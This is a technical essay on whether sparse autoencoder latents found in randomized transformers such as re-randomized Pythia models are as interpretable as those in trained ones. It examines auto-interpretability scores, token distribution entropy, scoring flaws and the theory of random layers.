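| Re-randomized, embeddings included, layer 20 | "Stark" | the city of Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | people or entities with authority over something |
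| Re-randomized, embeddings kept, layer 28 | "lat" | "latimes", "superlativeness", the surname Dovlatov | nouns or adjectives in various contexts |

All four latents clearly fire on a single token. The first fires on "trainers" whether the word means running shoes or tennis coaches, so it responds to the token rather than to either meaning. But only the description of the "small" latent is close to correct. Llama's descriptions tend to name a theme, which these latents lack.

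When Llama's description names the token, the score is close to perfect. In a separate list with fuzzing scores, latents from the re-randomized models that fire on "&", "record" and "vegetables" score 1.00, 0.97 and 0.96, and each description names its token. A latent that fires on "blind" scores 0.67, and its description begins "Various nouns of different types".

A description that only names the token can score well because random negatives seldom contain that token. If a token makes up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, a random passage of 32 tokens contains it about 0.3% of the time, so 100 random passages will probably not contain it. The description "the word 'trainers'" would therefore score equally well for a latent that fires on every "trainers" and for one that fires only when the word means shoes.

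Some latents in the random networks fire on several unrelated tokens and still score well. One scores 0.92 with Llama's description of it as a set of nouns including "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". Another scores 0.98 with a description that includes the year 2009, "governor", "achieved" and the ending "-ceiver". A list of words can accurately describe where a latent fires even if the words don't form a concept.

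### Token distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected the trained model's latents to be more abstract, meaning that they would depend more on what a text is about and less on which token is present. Their measure of this is the token distribution entropy. It takes the latent's strongest passages, the same ones that Llama used to write the description, and adds up the latent's activation on each vocabulary item. If A(v) is the total for item v, then

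p(v) = A(v) / Σ_u A(u)

H = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the latent's activation that falls on item v, and H is the entropy in bits. A latent that fires on a single item has an entropy of 0.

Suppose that 90% of a latent's activation falls on one token and 5% on each of two others. Then

H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 2 × (0.05 × 4.322) ≈ 0.57 bits.

If the activation is spread evenly over 16 tokens, each of the 16 terms is 1/16 × 4, so the total is 4 bits. The effective number of tokens is 2^H, about 1.5 for the first latent and 16 for the second.

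Heap and colleagues must have used a different scale, because their values range only from 0 to 0.74 even though some latents fire on a different token in every passage. They probably divided the entropy by some maximum. Their values can be compared with one another, but not with the two worked examples.

Entropy rises with depth in the trained models but not in the randomized ones, where it tends to be lower than in the trained models or the noise-embedding control. In the control it is high at all depths, as expected when a token has no fixed vector for a latent to detect. The following averages are for the individual latents printed for Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers.

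| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0–12 (8 latents) | Layers 16–28 (8 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise-embedding control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the earlier layers, the trained model looks like the randomized ones. In the later layers, its average entropy is the same as the control's, although the control's latents are uninterpretable. So high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because a latent that fires on arbitrary tokens also has high entropy.

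Heap and colleagues plot each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score for several layers of Pythia-6.9B. The control's latents have high entropy and low scores. In the randomized models, scores fall as entropy rises, so the latents that are easy to describe are the ones that fire on only a few tokens. The correlation is weaker in the trained model, which is the only one where some latents have both high entropy and a high score.

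The printed latents fit this account. Entropy is above 0.4 for 9 of the 16 latents from the trained model, all 16 from the control and none of the 32 from the two re-randomized models. Three of the trained model's latents score above 0.85, while the control's highest score is 0.57. One of the three fires on parts of surnames, and its printed passages are about Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Another relates to funerals. The third fires on numbers, which in its printed passages are house numbers in Austrian, Swiss, Italian and German street addresses.

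Combining entropy with the score is a better criterion than using either alone, because entropy excludes latents tied to one token and the score excludes latents with no describable pattern. However, the evidence for the combination comes from a single model, and Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary.

### Was this already known?

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that the result should not change anyone's mind about SAEs, because researchers had been fitting them to random weights since 2023. The commenter attributed the similar scores to single-token latents, which are the easiest kind to describe.

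The basic explanation goes back to Bricken and colleagues, who found single-token latents in their shuffled one-layer model and saw how these affected the automated score. But they sorted latents only into single-token and other, and only in one small model. Heap and colleagues added a graded measure and applied it across layers and model sizes. They found that the trained and randomized models differ more in deeper layers, which a one-layer model could not have shown. They also included a control, without which high entropy might have been mistaken for abstraction.

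The reply also describes a latent in a trained model that responds to position in the text, and claims that an SAE on a random transformer would have no similar latent. That may be right, but one example from a trained model is weak evidence about random ones. In the first layer of the fully re-randomized Pythia-6.9B, four of the five passages printed for a "provider" latent begin at the start of a document. So position may at least affect how strongly a random network's latents fire.

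### Where entropy goes wrong

Position is also a problem for the measure. A latent that fires at the start of every document has high entropy, because documents can start with almost any word, but its rule is trivial. The control's two latents at layer 28, which may well respond to position, have entropies of 0.46 and 0.47. If their description had been "the beginning of a document", they might well have been among the latents with high entropy and high scores.

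Tokenization can make a latent's entropy misleadingly high or low. At layer 28 of the trained model, one latent fires on pieces of the name Procter & Gamble in all five printed passages. Its entropy is 0.42, higher than that of any printed latent from the re-randomized models, probably because the name is made up of several tokens. Its description, which is about short fragments of words, scores 0.71, so the pipeline understates the clarity of one of the plainest latents in the list. The entropy of the "lat" latent should be close to zero, as if it had a single clear meaning, but it fires on a fragment shared by unrelated words.

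Firing on several related words also raises a latent's entropy. A latent that fires equally on "weeks", "months" and "years" has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and one that fires equally on "keep", "Keep", "keeping" and "Keeping" has 2 bits. These groupings are meaningful, but the embedding matrix of a trained model already places such words close together, so a latent for them requires no computation in the layers above.

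The most serious gap in entropy as a measure is that it ignores context. It measures how many different tokens a latent responds to, but a latent can respond to only one token and still be abstract in the relevant sense. For example, Bricken and colleagues' trained model has latents that fire on "the" mainly in mathematical prose. Such a latent must be using information from the surrounding text, but its entropy is near zero, the same as that of a latent that fires on every "the".

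Using only the passages where a latent fires most strongly also biases the measurement, because a latent that fires strongly on one token and weakly on dozens of others will look like a single-token latent.

### How much of a trained dictionary is tied to tokens

Single-token latents are common in trained models too. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) studied a public SAE for GPT-2 small and found that many of its latents mainly reflect simple statistics of the input. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

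Dooms and Wilhelm looked for such latents by passing each token in the vocabulary through the model, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and recording which latents fired. In layer 8, 76% of the latents fired for at least one token presented this way. They also labelled the first 21 latents by hand, nine as responding to a single token and four as responding to a small set of tokens, such as "solved", "addressed" and "resolved".

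Their explanation is that SAE training rewards memorising whatever is common. The loss is an average over all the tokens in the training text, and some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. A latent for a common token reduces the error every time that token appears, while one for a rare and subtle pattern hardly affects the average. The activations also stay close to the token even deep in the network. In every layer of the models they tested, more than 20% of activation vectors were closer to the vector for their own token in isolation than to that of any other token.

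If a third or more of the trained model's latents are tied to single tokens, they raise its average interpretability score for the same reason that such latents raise the random network's. Larger dictionaries probably make this worse, since Dooms and Wilhelm found that each latent responds to fewer tokens as the dictionary grows. Most of the dictionaries in Heap and colleagues' main experiments have more latents than the model's vocabulary has tokens.

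Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary item and to add the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

t is the current token, and W_lookup(t) is its entry in the table. Since the table already supplies the token's typical activation, the latents can specialise in what the context adds. With the table, fewer than 5% of latents fired on any token in isolation. In a blind comparison, 20 latents from each SAE were rated for complexity on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). For TopK SAEs, the average rating was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it, though Dooms and Wilhelm warn that the sample is small.

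They tested the method only on trained models. On a random network, the table should capture most of what the latents now capture. If the remaining latents were hard to describe in the random network but easy to describe in the trained one, ordinary interpretability scores might distinguish the two networks after all.

Their paper also includes a direct measure of dependence on context, which is the main thing entropy misses, so the two would complement each other well. They take the passage on which a latent fires most strongly and feed the model only its last token, then the last two, then the last three, until the latent reaches 90% of its full activation. A latent that fires on every "the" needs one token, while a latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose needs enough context to show that the text is mathematical. The measure would still miss the abstraction in a latent that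 fires on "weeks", "months" and "years" wherever they occur, since one token is enough to activate it. It could also mislead for positional latents, because shortening a passage changes the position of every token in it.

### Harder negatives

One could also fix the scores by choosing negatives that contain the same token in other contexts. For example, Llama's description of the house-number latent mentions numbers used as identifiers, counters or reference values. This is too broad, but it scores 0.96 because the negatives rarely require a finer distinction. If the negatives were passages where the latent does not fire on the same numbers, such as football scores and software versions, the current description would not reliably distinguish them from addresses, and its AUROC would fall towards 0.5. A better description, such as "house numbers in street addresses", would still score well.

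The "vegetables" latent may have hardly any such negatives, because it seems to fire on every occurrence of the word. The researcher can report the share of a token's occurrences on which the latent fires. If that share is close to 100%, the researcher can classify the latent as tied to the token and leave it out of the contextual test, which matters only for latents that sometimes do not fire on their token.

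In a TopK SAE, a latent can be inactive because 32 others had larger values at that position, which has little to do with what the text means. It would be safer to use only occurrences where the latent's value before the TopK step is also low.

The marks in a fuzzing test also need care, because they can reveal which passages are positive. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 latents of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their descriptions. Most of the positive passages had the latent's strongest token exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.98, averaged over the share of positives accepted and the share of negatives rejected. The language models that did the scoring got 0.84. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so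 Chen had to reconstruct them, and the rule's score drops to 0.88 if the marks on negatives are placed at random. But a rule that only counts the marks scores 0.97 wherever they are placed.

Chen found a related flaw in the current version of EleutherAI's software, which always marks the same position in its fuzzing negatives. Heap and colleagues built on an earlier version. A flaw like this might explain some strange results. For example, one latent in the fully re-randomized model fires on the fragment "thel", which comes from the name Ethel in most of the printed passages. Its description is about organizations and places where people gather, yet it scores 0.94. Another possible explanation is that the latent fires on other words in the passages used for scoring.

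Heap and colleagues' control suggests that the flaw did not matter much in their experiments. The control's latents did not score above chance, as they would have if Llama had been relying on the marks alone. Chen likewise found little sign that the language models followed the middle-token cue, although only 16 test items per scorer could have revealed it.

The problem is easy to avoid when the negatives contain the same token as the positives, because the researcher can mark that token in both. Chen proves that if the marks follow the same distribution in both, no rule based on the marks alone can beat chance. Chen also recommends scoring each latent with a description taken from another latent. If the score stays high, it can't be due to the description.

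While same-token negatives penalise descriptions that ignore the context, negatives with a similar meaning penalise descriptions that claim a concept when the latent responds only to a word. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), human annotators see a description and two texts, one that strongly activates the latent and one that is similar in meaning but doesn't activate it, and choose the text that the description fits better. For the "trainers" latent, the second text might be about tennis coaches without using the word "trainers". The description "people who train others" would then do little to help annotators choose, while "the word 'trainers'" would identify the right text.

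### Scores by entropy band

Harder negatives alone would not put the trained model ahead, because a latent that fires on every occurrence of a word easily passes a test that uses them, as Bricken and colleagues found with their shuffled model. The comparison must also avoid averaging these single-token latents with the rest. The invented scores below show how much this can matter.

| Entropy | Trained: latents | Trained: mean score | Random: latents | Random: mean score |
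|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 bit | 40 | 0.93 | 85 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 3 bits | 30 | 0.85 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Over 3 bits | 30 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.55 |
| All | 100 | 0.87 | 100 | 0.87 |

The trained model scores higher in every band, but the overall averages are the same because most of the random model's latents are in the band where high scores are easy. Heap and colleagues' plot already suggests this kind of pattern, but a table would show how large the differences are.

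A sample of 100 latents per SAE is too small to estimate the average score in each entropy band. With 5 latents in the top band and a standard deviation of 0.11, as in the printed scores, the 95% interval for the band's average extends about 0.10 to either side. It would be better to compute the entropy of every latent first and then draw 100 from each band for scoring. Computing entropy requires no calls to a language model. The share of latents in each band should also be reported, because band averages alone would make a dictionary with three excellent high-entropy latents and 30,000 single-token ones look impressive. Latents like the one for "the" in mathematical prose would still fall in the bottom band, so the same table should be made for the minimum context length.

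### Scoring without explanations

Llama's descriptions are often poor, so another option is to evaluate interpretability without them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

The first is intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the latent at a similar strength, and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate it. The active tokens are marked, and the intruder has about the same number of marks on random tokens. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 latents. It correlated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same latents (0.84), with fuzzing scores (0.69), and with detection scores (0.50).

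The second method, example embedding scoring, uses a small model that turns each passage into a vector. A latent scores well if passages that activate it are closer to one another than to passages that don't. This takes much less compute, but most scores were close to chance. Only the strongest tenth of activations did noticeably better, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.70.

Paulo and Belrose ran both methods only on SAEs for a trained model, SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, so we have no direct evidence of how random networks would score. Intruder detection would probably overrate their latents. If four passages have "trainers" marked and a fifth has some other word marked, anybody can find the intruder, and a vague description can no longer lower the score. The random network's latents might therefore score even higher than they do in fuzzing. The same fix would work here, using an intruder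 that has the same token marked in a context where the latent does not fire.

Example embedding scoring might separate the two kinds of network better because its small model compares whole passages and gives little weight to the marked token, which Paulo and Belrose consider the method's main weakness. Passages about tennis clubs, medical simulators and shoes share little beyond one word, so the "trainers" latent should score poorly, while the passages for the trained model's funeral latent should be more alike. With scores this close to chance, however, testing this would require a large sample of latents.

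## Why random networks keep the sparse structure of their input

The randomized Pythia models have learned nothing, so their readable latents must come from the text, the random layers, or both. Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The preservation hypothesis is that the input is already in superposition and random layers leave it that way. The creation hypothesis is that random layers sharpen sparse structure, or even produce it from input that has none. Their toy experiments give some support to both hypotheses but do not show which matters more in transformers.

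Text may already be in superposition when it enters the network. Before the first layer, the activation vector at each position is the embedding of one token. It equals Ez, where E is a matrix with one column per vocabulary item and z is a list of about 50,000 numbers, all zero except for a single 1. No code for a non-zero vector could be sparser, and this one exists for any matrix E whose columns differ, including a random one. In Pythia-70M, it represents about 50,000 features in 512 dimensions. Later layers may preserve only part of this code.

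### Multiplication by a random matrix

Suppose that an activation vector is a sparse combination of dictionary directions plus some noise:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, and z holds the feature strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W leaves z unchanged, so each feature is active on the same inputs and at the same strength. Only its direction changes, from a column of D to the matching column of WD. An SAE fitted to Wx could therefore learn the same latents as one fitted to x, with different decoder directions. The latents would also have the same auto-interpretability scores, since these depend only on where a latent fires.

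In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). A matrix that doubles the horizontal coordinate moves them to (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87). The cosine between B and C rises from −0.5 to 0.14, so they interfere differently, but the three directions are still separate. A matrix that instead sets the vertical coordinate to zero moves both B and C to (−0.5, 0), and no method can tell them apart.

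The argument fails when W merges directions, as it can when it has fewer output dimensions than input dimensions. It also fails in practice when W shrinks a feature so much that later noise makes it undetectable. Neither is a serious risk for a large, square random matrix, which is invertible with probability one and typically changes the cosine between two given vectors by only about 1/√d, or 0.04 in 512 dimensions.

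The argument also applies only when the input has a sparse code. The noise-embedding control has none, because its token vectors never repeat. If x is Gaussian noise, Wx is also Gaussian noise, so random matrices alone cannot create sparse features. Under the creation hypothesis, the nonlinear parts of the network must therefore play a role.

### Angles after a random ReLU layer

The simplest nonlinear case is a layer that multiplies by a random matrix and then applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. There is no longer an exact new dictionary, because the layer's response to two features together is not the sum of its responses to each. But we can still calculate how similar two inputs are after the layer. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, study wide layers with random weights and no biases. If the angle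 between two inputs is θ, the cosine between the outputs is

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

Earlier work derived this formula for Gaussian weights. Tsuchida and colleagues prove it for every weight distribution that is the same in all directions, and show that it holds approximately for many others with mean zero. Simulated layers with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units followed the formula closely.

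For two inputs at right angles, sin θ is 1 and cos θ is 0, so the output cosine is 1/π, or about 0.32. The table gives this case and two others.

| Input cosine | Input angle | Output cosine | Output angle | Output cosine after removing the common offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.32 | 71° | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.61 | 52° | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.91 | 25° | 0.87 |

The layer makes all three pairs more similar, and the least similar pair changes most. The review *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same pattern in random ReLU layers, which shrink large angles more than small ones. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) finds that the distortion vanishes for small angles. But the result depends on the biases. According to *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021), a random ReLU layer approximately preserves distances if it is wide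 and its random biases are large enough.

The added similarity matters less to an SAE than its size would imply, because much of it comes from an offset that all outputs share. ReLU outputs are never negative, so every output vector has a component along the same all-positive direction. If the inputs have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions, this offset makes up 1/π of the squared length of each output. An SAE can subtract it with the bias b_pre. The last column of the table shows the cosines after this subtraction, calculated as (cos θ′ − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π). The outputs for the orthogonal inputs are orthogonal again, and the other two pairs are slightly less similar than they were before the layer.

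Pythia's MLPs use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, so these figures are only a guide. But they show that a single random layer keeps different tokens distinct and similar inputs similar.

### What depth does

Stacking such layers is more damaging because each layer's input includes the previous layer's offset. The cosine between two inputs that start at right angles rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three, 0.68 after four and 0.87 after ten. Tsuchida and colleagues prove that the angle between any two inputs approaches zero as depth grows, and conclude that a deep random network loses much of the information in its input.

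A transformer avoids most of this through its residual connections, the additions that build up the residual stream and keep the original vector in the sum. If the block's output is random and α times as long as its input, the cosine c between two vectors becomes

c′ = (c + α² f(c)) / (1 + α²)

where f is the ReLU formula above. With α = 1, one block takes orthogonal inputs to 0.16 instead of 0.32. With α² = 1/12, twelve blocks take them to 0.24, whereas twelve plain ReLU layers take them to 0.90. How far the vectors converge therefore depends heavily on the size of the updates relative to the residual stream.

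### One token in a randomized transformer

Attention makes token vectors converge in a different way, by mixing in information from other positions. In a trained model, attention can select a relevant word, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. In a random model, the attention scores don't reflect which words are relevant. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, assume that every position receives the average of the whole passage, multiplied by a random matrix. They prove that this holds in the limit of very wide query and key vectors, and their simulations at a width of about 512 agree well with the theory.

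In a copy of Pythia-6.9B with everything but the embeddings re-randomized, the passages printed for one layer 24 latent are about earning cryptocurrency by "completing tasks" and about the "varied tasks" of mitochondria. Following the token "tasks" through the network shows how a latent can respond to it in both passages.

The token "tasks" enters the network as its embedding, the same vector in both contexts. In each layer, attention adds a transformed average of the surrounding text, which differs between the cryptocurrency page and the biology page but is nearly the same for every token on a given page. The MLP then adds a random but fixed function of the current vector. As long as that vector is mostly the embedding of "tasks", the MLP's contribution is also mostly the same in both contexts. So the MLPs change the direction that represents "tasks", but each layer still has such a direction,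 and a separate SAE at each layer can find it.

The context can still overwhelm the token if attention adds too much of it. Suppose that a passage has n tokens with orthogonal vectors of equal length, and that attention updates have relative strength α. The formulas of Noci and colleagues then give an average cosine between tokens after L layers of

ρ = (G − 1) / (n + G − 1), where G = (1 + α²)^L

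For 100 tokens and 12 layers, α = 1 gives G = 4,096 and ρ = 0.98. The tokens in the passage have become almost parallel, which researchers call rank collapse. With α² = 1/12, G is 2.6 and ρ is 0.02. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also reports that token representations can become practically identical after 12 layers at initialization, and that scaling each block's output by 1/√N, where N is the number of layers, prevents this. Noci and colleagues show that this kind of scaling approximately preserves the angles between tokens even at infinite depth, while residual connections without it only slow the collapse.

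A latent could detect the token in either case. If the embedding of "tasks" has length 1 in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, and we leave out the MLPs, the dot product of the activation vector with that embedding is 1 plus an error from the context. The context part has squared length (G − 1)/n, or about 41 when α = 1, but its direction is unrelated to the embedding, so its dot product with the embedding is typically √(41/4,096), or 0.10. With α² = 1/12, it is 0.002. If the embeddings are random, even the closest of 50,000 other tokens has a dot product of only about 0.07 with the embedding of "tasks". A latent that fires when the dot product exceeds 0.5 would therefore respond to "tasks" and almost nothing else.

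SAE training may not find this latent. With α = 1, the token accounts for only about 2% of the vector's squared length, so an SAE that minimises squared error would use most of its latents for the context. With α² = 1/12, the token accounts for 98%. Heap and colleagues found single-token latents even at layer 28 of their randomized models, so the context probably does not dominate the vector there.

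The same arithmetic explains why random networks have so few latents for topics. The attention average includes every word of the context, so a latent could in principle detect that "mitochondria" occurred nearby. But in a passage of 100 tokens, each word's vector is scaled to a hundredth of its length, and so to a ten-thousandth of its squared length. Representing that word would reduce an SAE's reconstruction error by almost nothing. A trained attention head can give one relevant word most of the weight, which makes a latent for that word useful.

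Real attention is not exactly uniform, but the average over positions still dominates. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studies stacks of random attention layers without residual connections, and treats uniform attention as the extreme case, in which only the component shared by all positions survives. When attention is random but not uniform, the other components survive, but each attention matrix shrinks them by a factor of about √T, where T is the number of tokens. For 1,024 tokens, that factor is 32.

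*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes a more serious exception, called entropy collapse, in which large random query and key weights make attention concentrate on a few positions. This may matter for the re-randomized models because their weights have the same variance as trained ones. Their attention could concentrate on certain words, but which words would be unrelated to meaning.

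A language model also attends only to earlier positions, while Noci and colleagues average over the whole passage. Near the start of a document, the average covers only a few tokens, so the averaged vector is longer and each token contributes more to it. Random networks therefore carry some information about position, which may be why several of their latents fire most strongly near the start of a document.

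Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) give a general proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that random transformers do not erase their input. Two different prompts almost never give the same final vector at the last token. To prove this, they fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors.

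The theorem guarantees that the vectors are not exactly equal, but not that they are far enough apart for an SAE to use the difference. The vectors for two tokens can have a cosine similarity of 0.999999 and still be distinct. The theorem also applies to trained models, because ordinary gradient descent preserves the property. Random layers therefore keep much more than token identity, but token identity is the easiest part for a sparse latent to detect.

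### Experiments on toy data and word vectors

Heap and colleagues examined both hypotheses with small, random two-layer MLPs with a ReLU between the layers. Their simplest experiment has three features in two dimensions. For each of 10,000 samples, they drew three feature strengths from a Lomax distribution, which has a heavy tail. Half the values are below 1, but one in eleven is above 10 and about one in a hundred is above 100. When a sample is large, one feature usually accounts for most of it, so the points form three arms around the origin, one for each feature.

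The arms were still visible after the random MLP, which supports the idea that random networks preserve sparse structure. This is unsurprising, since a ReLU network without biases always maps a straight ray from the origin to another straight ray. Fewer points lay between the arms after the MLP, which hints that random networks also create sparse structure, but this evidence comes from a single two-dimensional illustration.

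In a larger experiment, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with random feature directions and about five features active in each sample. For comparison, they generated Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. They passed both datasets through a random MLP with 1,024 hidden units and fitted SAEs to the inputs and the outputs, with ten random seeds.

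With an intermediate sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the true feature directions of the sparse inputs almost perfectly. The outputs have no known true directions to compare with, because the MLP is nonlinear. Heap and colleagues therefore tested for superposition indirectly, by varying the sparsity penalty and recording how sparse the code was at each level of explained variance. They treated good reconstruction from a very sparse code as a sign of superposition.

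As expected, SAEs needed a much less sparse code for the Gaussian inputs than for the inputs with sparse features to reach the same explained variance. This gap nearly closed after the random MLP, and the outputs from Gaussian noise could be coded considerably more sparsely than the noise itself. Heap and colleagues conclude that random MLPs produce fairly sparse outputs almost regardless of the input, which is their main evidence for the creation hypothesis.

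But data can be easy for an SAE to reconstruct without containing sparse features. Even a linear random layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. If Gaussian noise is spread evenly over 256 dimensions, a square random matrix concentrates its variance so that the effective number of dimensions is about 128 (the squared sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of their squares). The SAE then has effectively fewer directions to reconstruct, although the data are still Gaussian and contain no features. This could account for part of the improvement. Repeating the experiment with a linear random layer would show how much of it the ReLU contributes.

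The last experiment used real word vectors from GloVe, an older set of embeddings based on which words occur near each other. Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and to Gaussian controls, before and after passing each through a random MLP. The GloVe vectors were easier to code than the controls, but by a smaller margin than the toy data. Both sets became easier to code after the random MLP. This experiment used only one random seed.

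The test covers only part of the preservation hypothesis, so the small margin is limited evidence against it. Each word appears once in the GloVe data, so a latent for a single word would help with only one data point out of 400,000. An SAE does well here only if many words share features, such as being plural or naming an animal. The test leaves out the repetition of tokens in running text, which makes single-token latents worthwhile even without superposition within the embeddings.

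Heap and colleagues do not choose between the hypotheses, but the hypotheses do not explain every result equally well. If random layers make any input easier to code, that could help explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of random transformers so well. It cannot alone explain the interpretability scores, because structure that a layer creates from noise is unrelated to the text, so a description of the text could not predict where the resulting latents fire. A latent can be described only if information about the words reaches it, and the simplest way for that to happen is for random layers to preserve token identity. The layers may also make the vectors for different tokens easier to separate.

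### Random layers with trained embeddings

Random layers can do more than pass their input along. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's layers at their random initial values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a prediction. Training could therefore change how the network encodes its inputs and reads its outputs, but not the function the layers compute.

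They tested two-layer models with a width of 1,024 on four tasks: addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives median accuracy on test problems over ten random restarts.

| Task | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Only embeddings trained | Only unembedding trained |
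|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Balancing parentheses | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

With the input and output layers trained and the layers between them left random, the network solved every task. On the marked-value task, the random layers' attention patterns resembled those of induction heads, which are attention heads found in trained models that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained models.

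Zhong and Andreas attribute this to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network computes many different functions in different low-dimensional parts of its activation space, and training places the embeddings where the network already computes something useful. This requires a wide network. At a width of 16, the same method reached only 1.3% accuracy on modular addition and 7.5% on the marked-value task. When they trained random networks to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply once the target was more than about 12 dimensions wide.

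Random transformers also did badly on tasks that need a lot of stored information. In one test, a random transformer memorised 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 had a prediction loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32. The random transformer's text was mostly grammatical but made little sense.

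Zhong and Andreas trained their embeddings through the random layers, so the embeddings were adapted to those particular weights. In the randomized Pythia models that Heap and colleagues studied, the embeddings are either random or adapted to the original layers, which have been randomized. Zhong and Andreas's results therefore do not show that the SAEs of Heap and colleagues were picking up useful computation in random transformers.

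Training an SAE on an untrained model is closer to the setup in the right-hand column of the table, where only the readout is trained, although an SAE has no task to learn. In that setup, the random network did poorly on three of the four tasks. On modular addition, the trained readout reached 48% on the training problems and almost nothing on new ones, so it had memorised answers without finding a procedure. Random layers contain useful computations, but ordinary inputs mostly don't trigger them in a form that a simple readout can use.

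Zhong and Andreas suggested applying learned dictionaries and automated labelling to their models. These models would be a good test because their embeddings make the random layers perform a known computation. If an SAE found latents for that computation, such as the running carry in ten-digit addition, it would show that a dictionary can detect more than token identity in random layers when more is present.

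## Whether latents describe the data, the architecture or learned computation

A language model's activations depend on both the text it receives and how it processes that text. Bricken and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an SAE therefore picks up properties of both the dataset and the model, and that an interesting latent could come from either. A transformer with random weights still has attention, MLPs and a residual stream, so the model's contribution can be further divided into what comes from its architecture and what comes from training.

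One way to find a latent's source is to consider which changes would make it disappear. If it comes from the data, different text would remove it. If it comes from the architecture, it would remain with new random weights but not with a different network design. If it comes from training, replacing the learned weights with random ones would remove it. Many latents have more than one source, since even a latent produced by training needs suitable text to activate it. The claim that SAEs reveal what a model has learned depends on whether the latents need training at all.

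### Clear and hard cases

The "trainers" latent in the step-0 model clearly comes from the data. It exists because the word recurs, and almost any weights that keep tokens distinct would produce it. A latent that Bricken and colleagues found in two separately trained one-layer models is harder to classify. It fires mainly on "pone", which stands for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". It is active on one token in 5,000 because the training text contains so many scientific papers. An untrained network would probably yield a very similar latent. But the trained models use theirs to predict the full stop that follows "pone", which an untrained network can't do.

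A latent in a random network that fires at the start of documents would clearly reflect the architecture, because attention averages over fewer tokens there, whatever the weights are. Latents that depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, are harder to classify. Bricken and colleagues found several latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. One fires more on letters and another on digits. They predict similar continuations, except that the digit latent makes further digits less likely, probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into a single token, so one digit token does not follow another. This rule is set before training and is the same in every randomized copy of the model, but only a trained model can use it to make predictions.

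Induction latents clearly come from training. Such a latent fires on "Harry" only if "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in the text, and it helps the model predict "Potter". This requires attention to focus on one particular earlier word, which the nearly uniform attention in a random network hardly ever does.

Geographic features are harder to classify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance predicted) of about 0.45, and they still gave about 0.38 after passing through randomized layers. A latent for Scandinavian cities could therefore appear in a Pythia model with trained embeddings and random layers. It would come from the training of the embeddings, but the layers would not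 have computed it. Whether it reflects learned computation depends on whether looking up a trained embedding counts as computation.

### The sceptical argument

In the 2025 version of their paper, Heap and colleagues come close to the following argument:

1. A method that reveals learned computation should give different results on a model that has learned nothing.
2. SAEs give similar results on trained and randomized transformers.
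3. So SAEs do not reveal learned computation.

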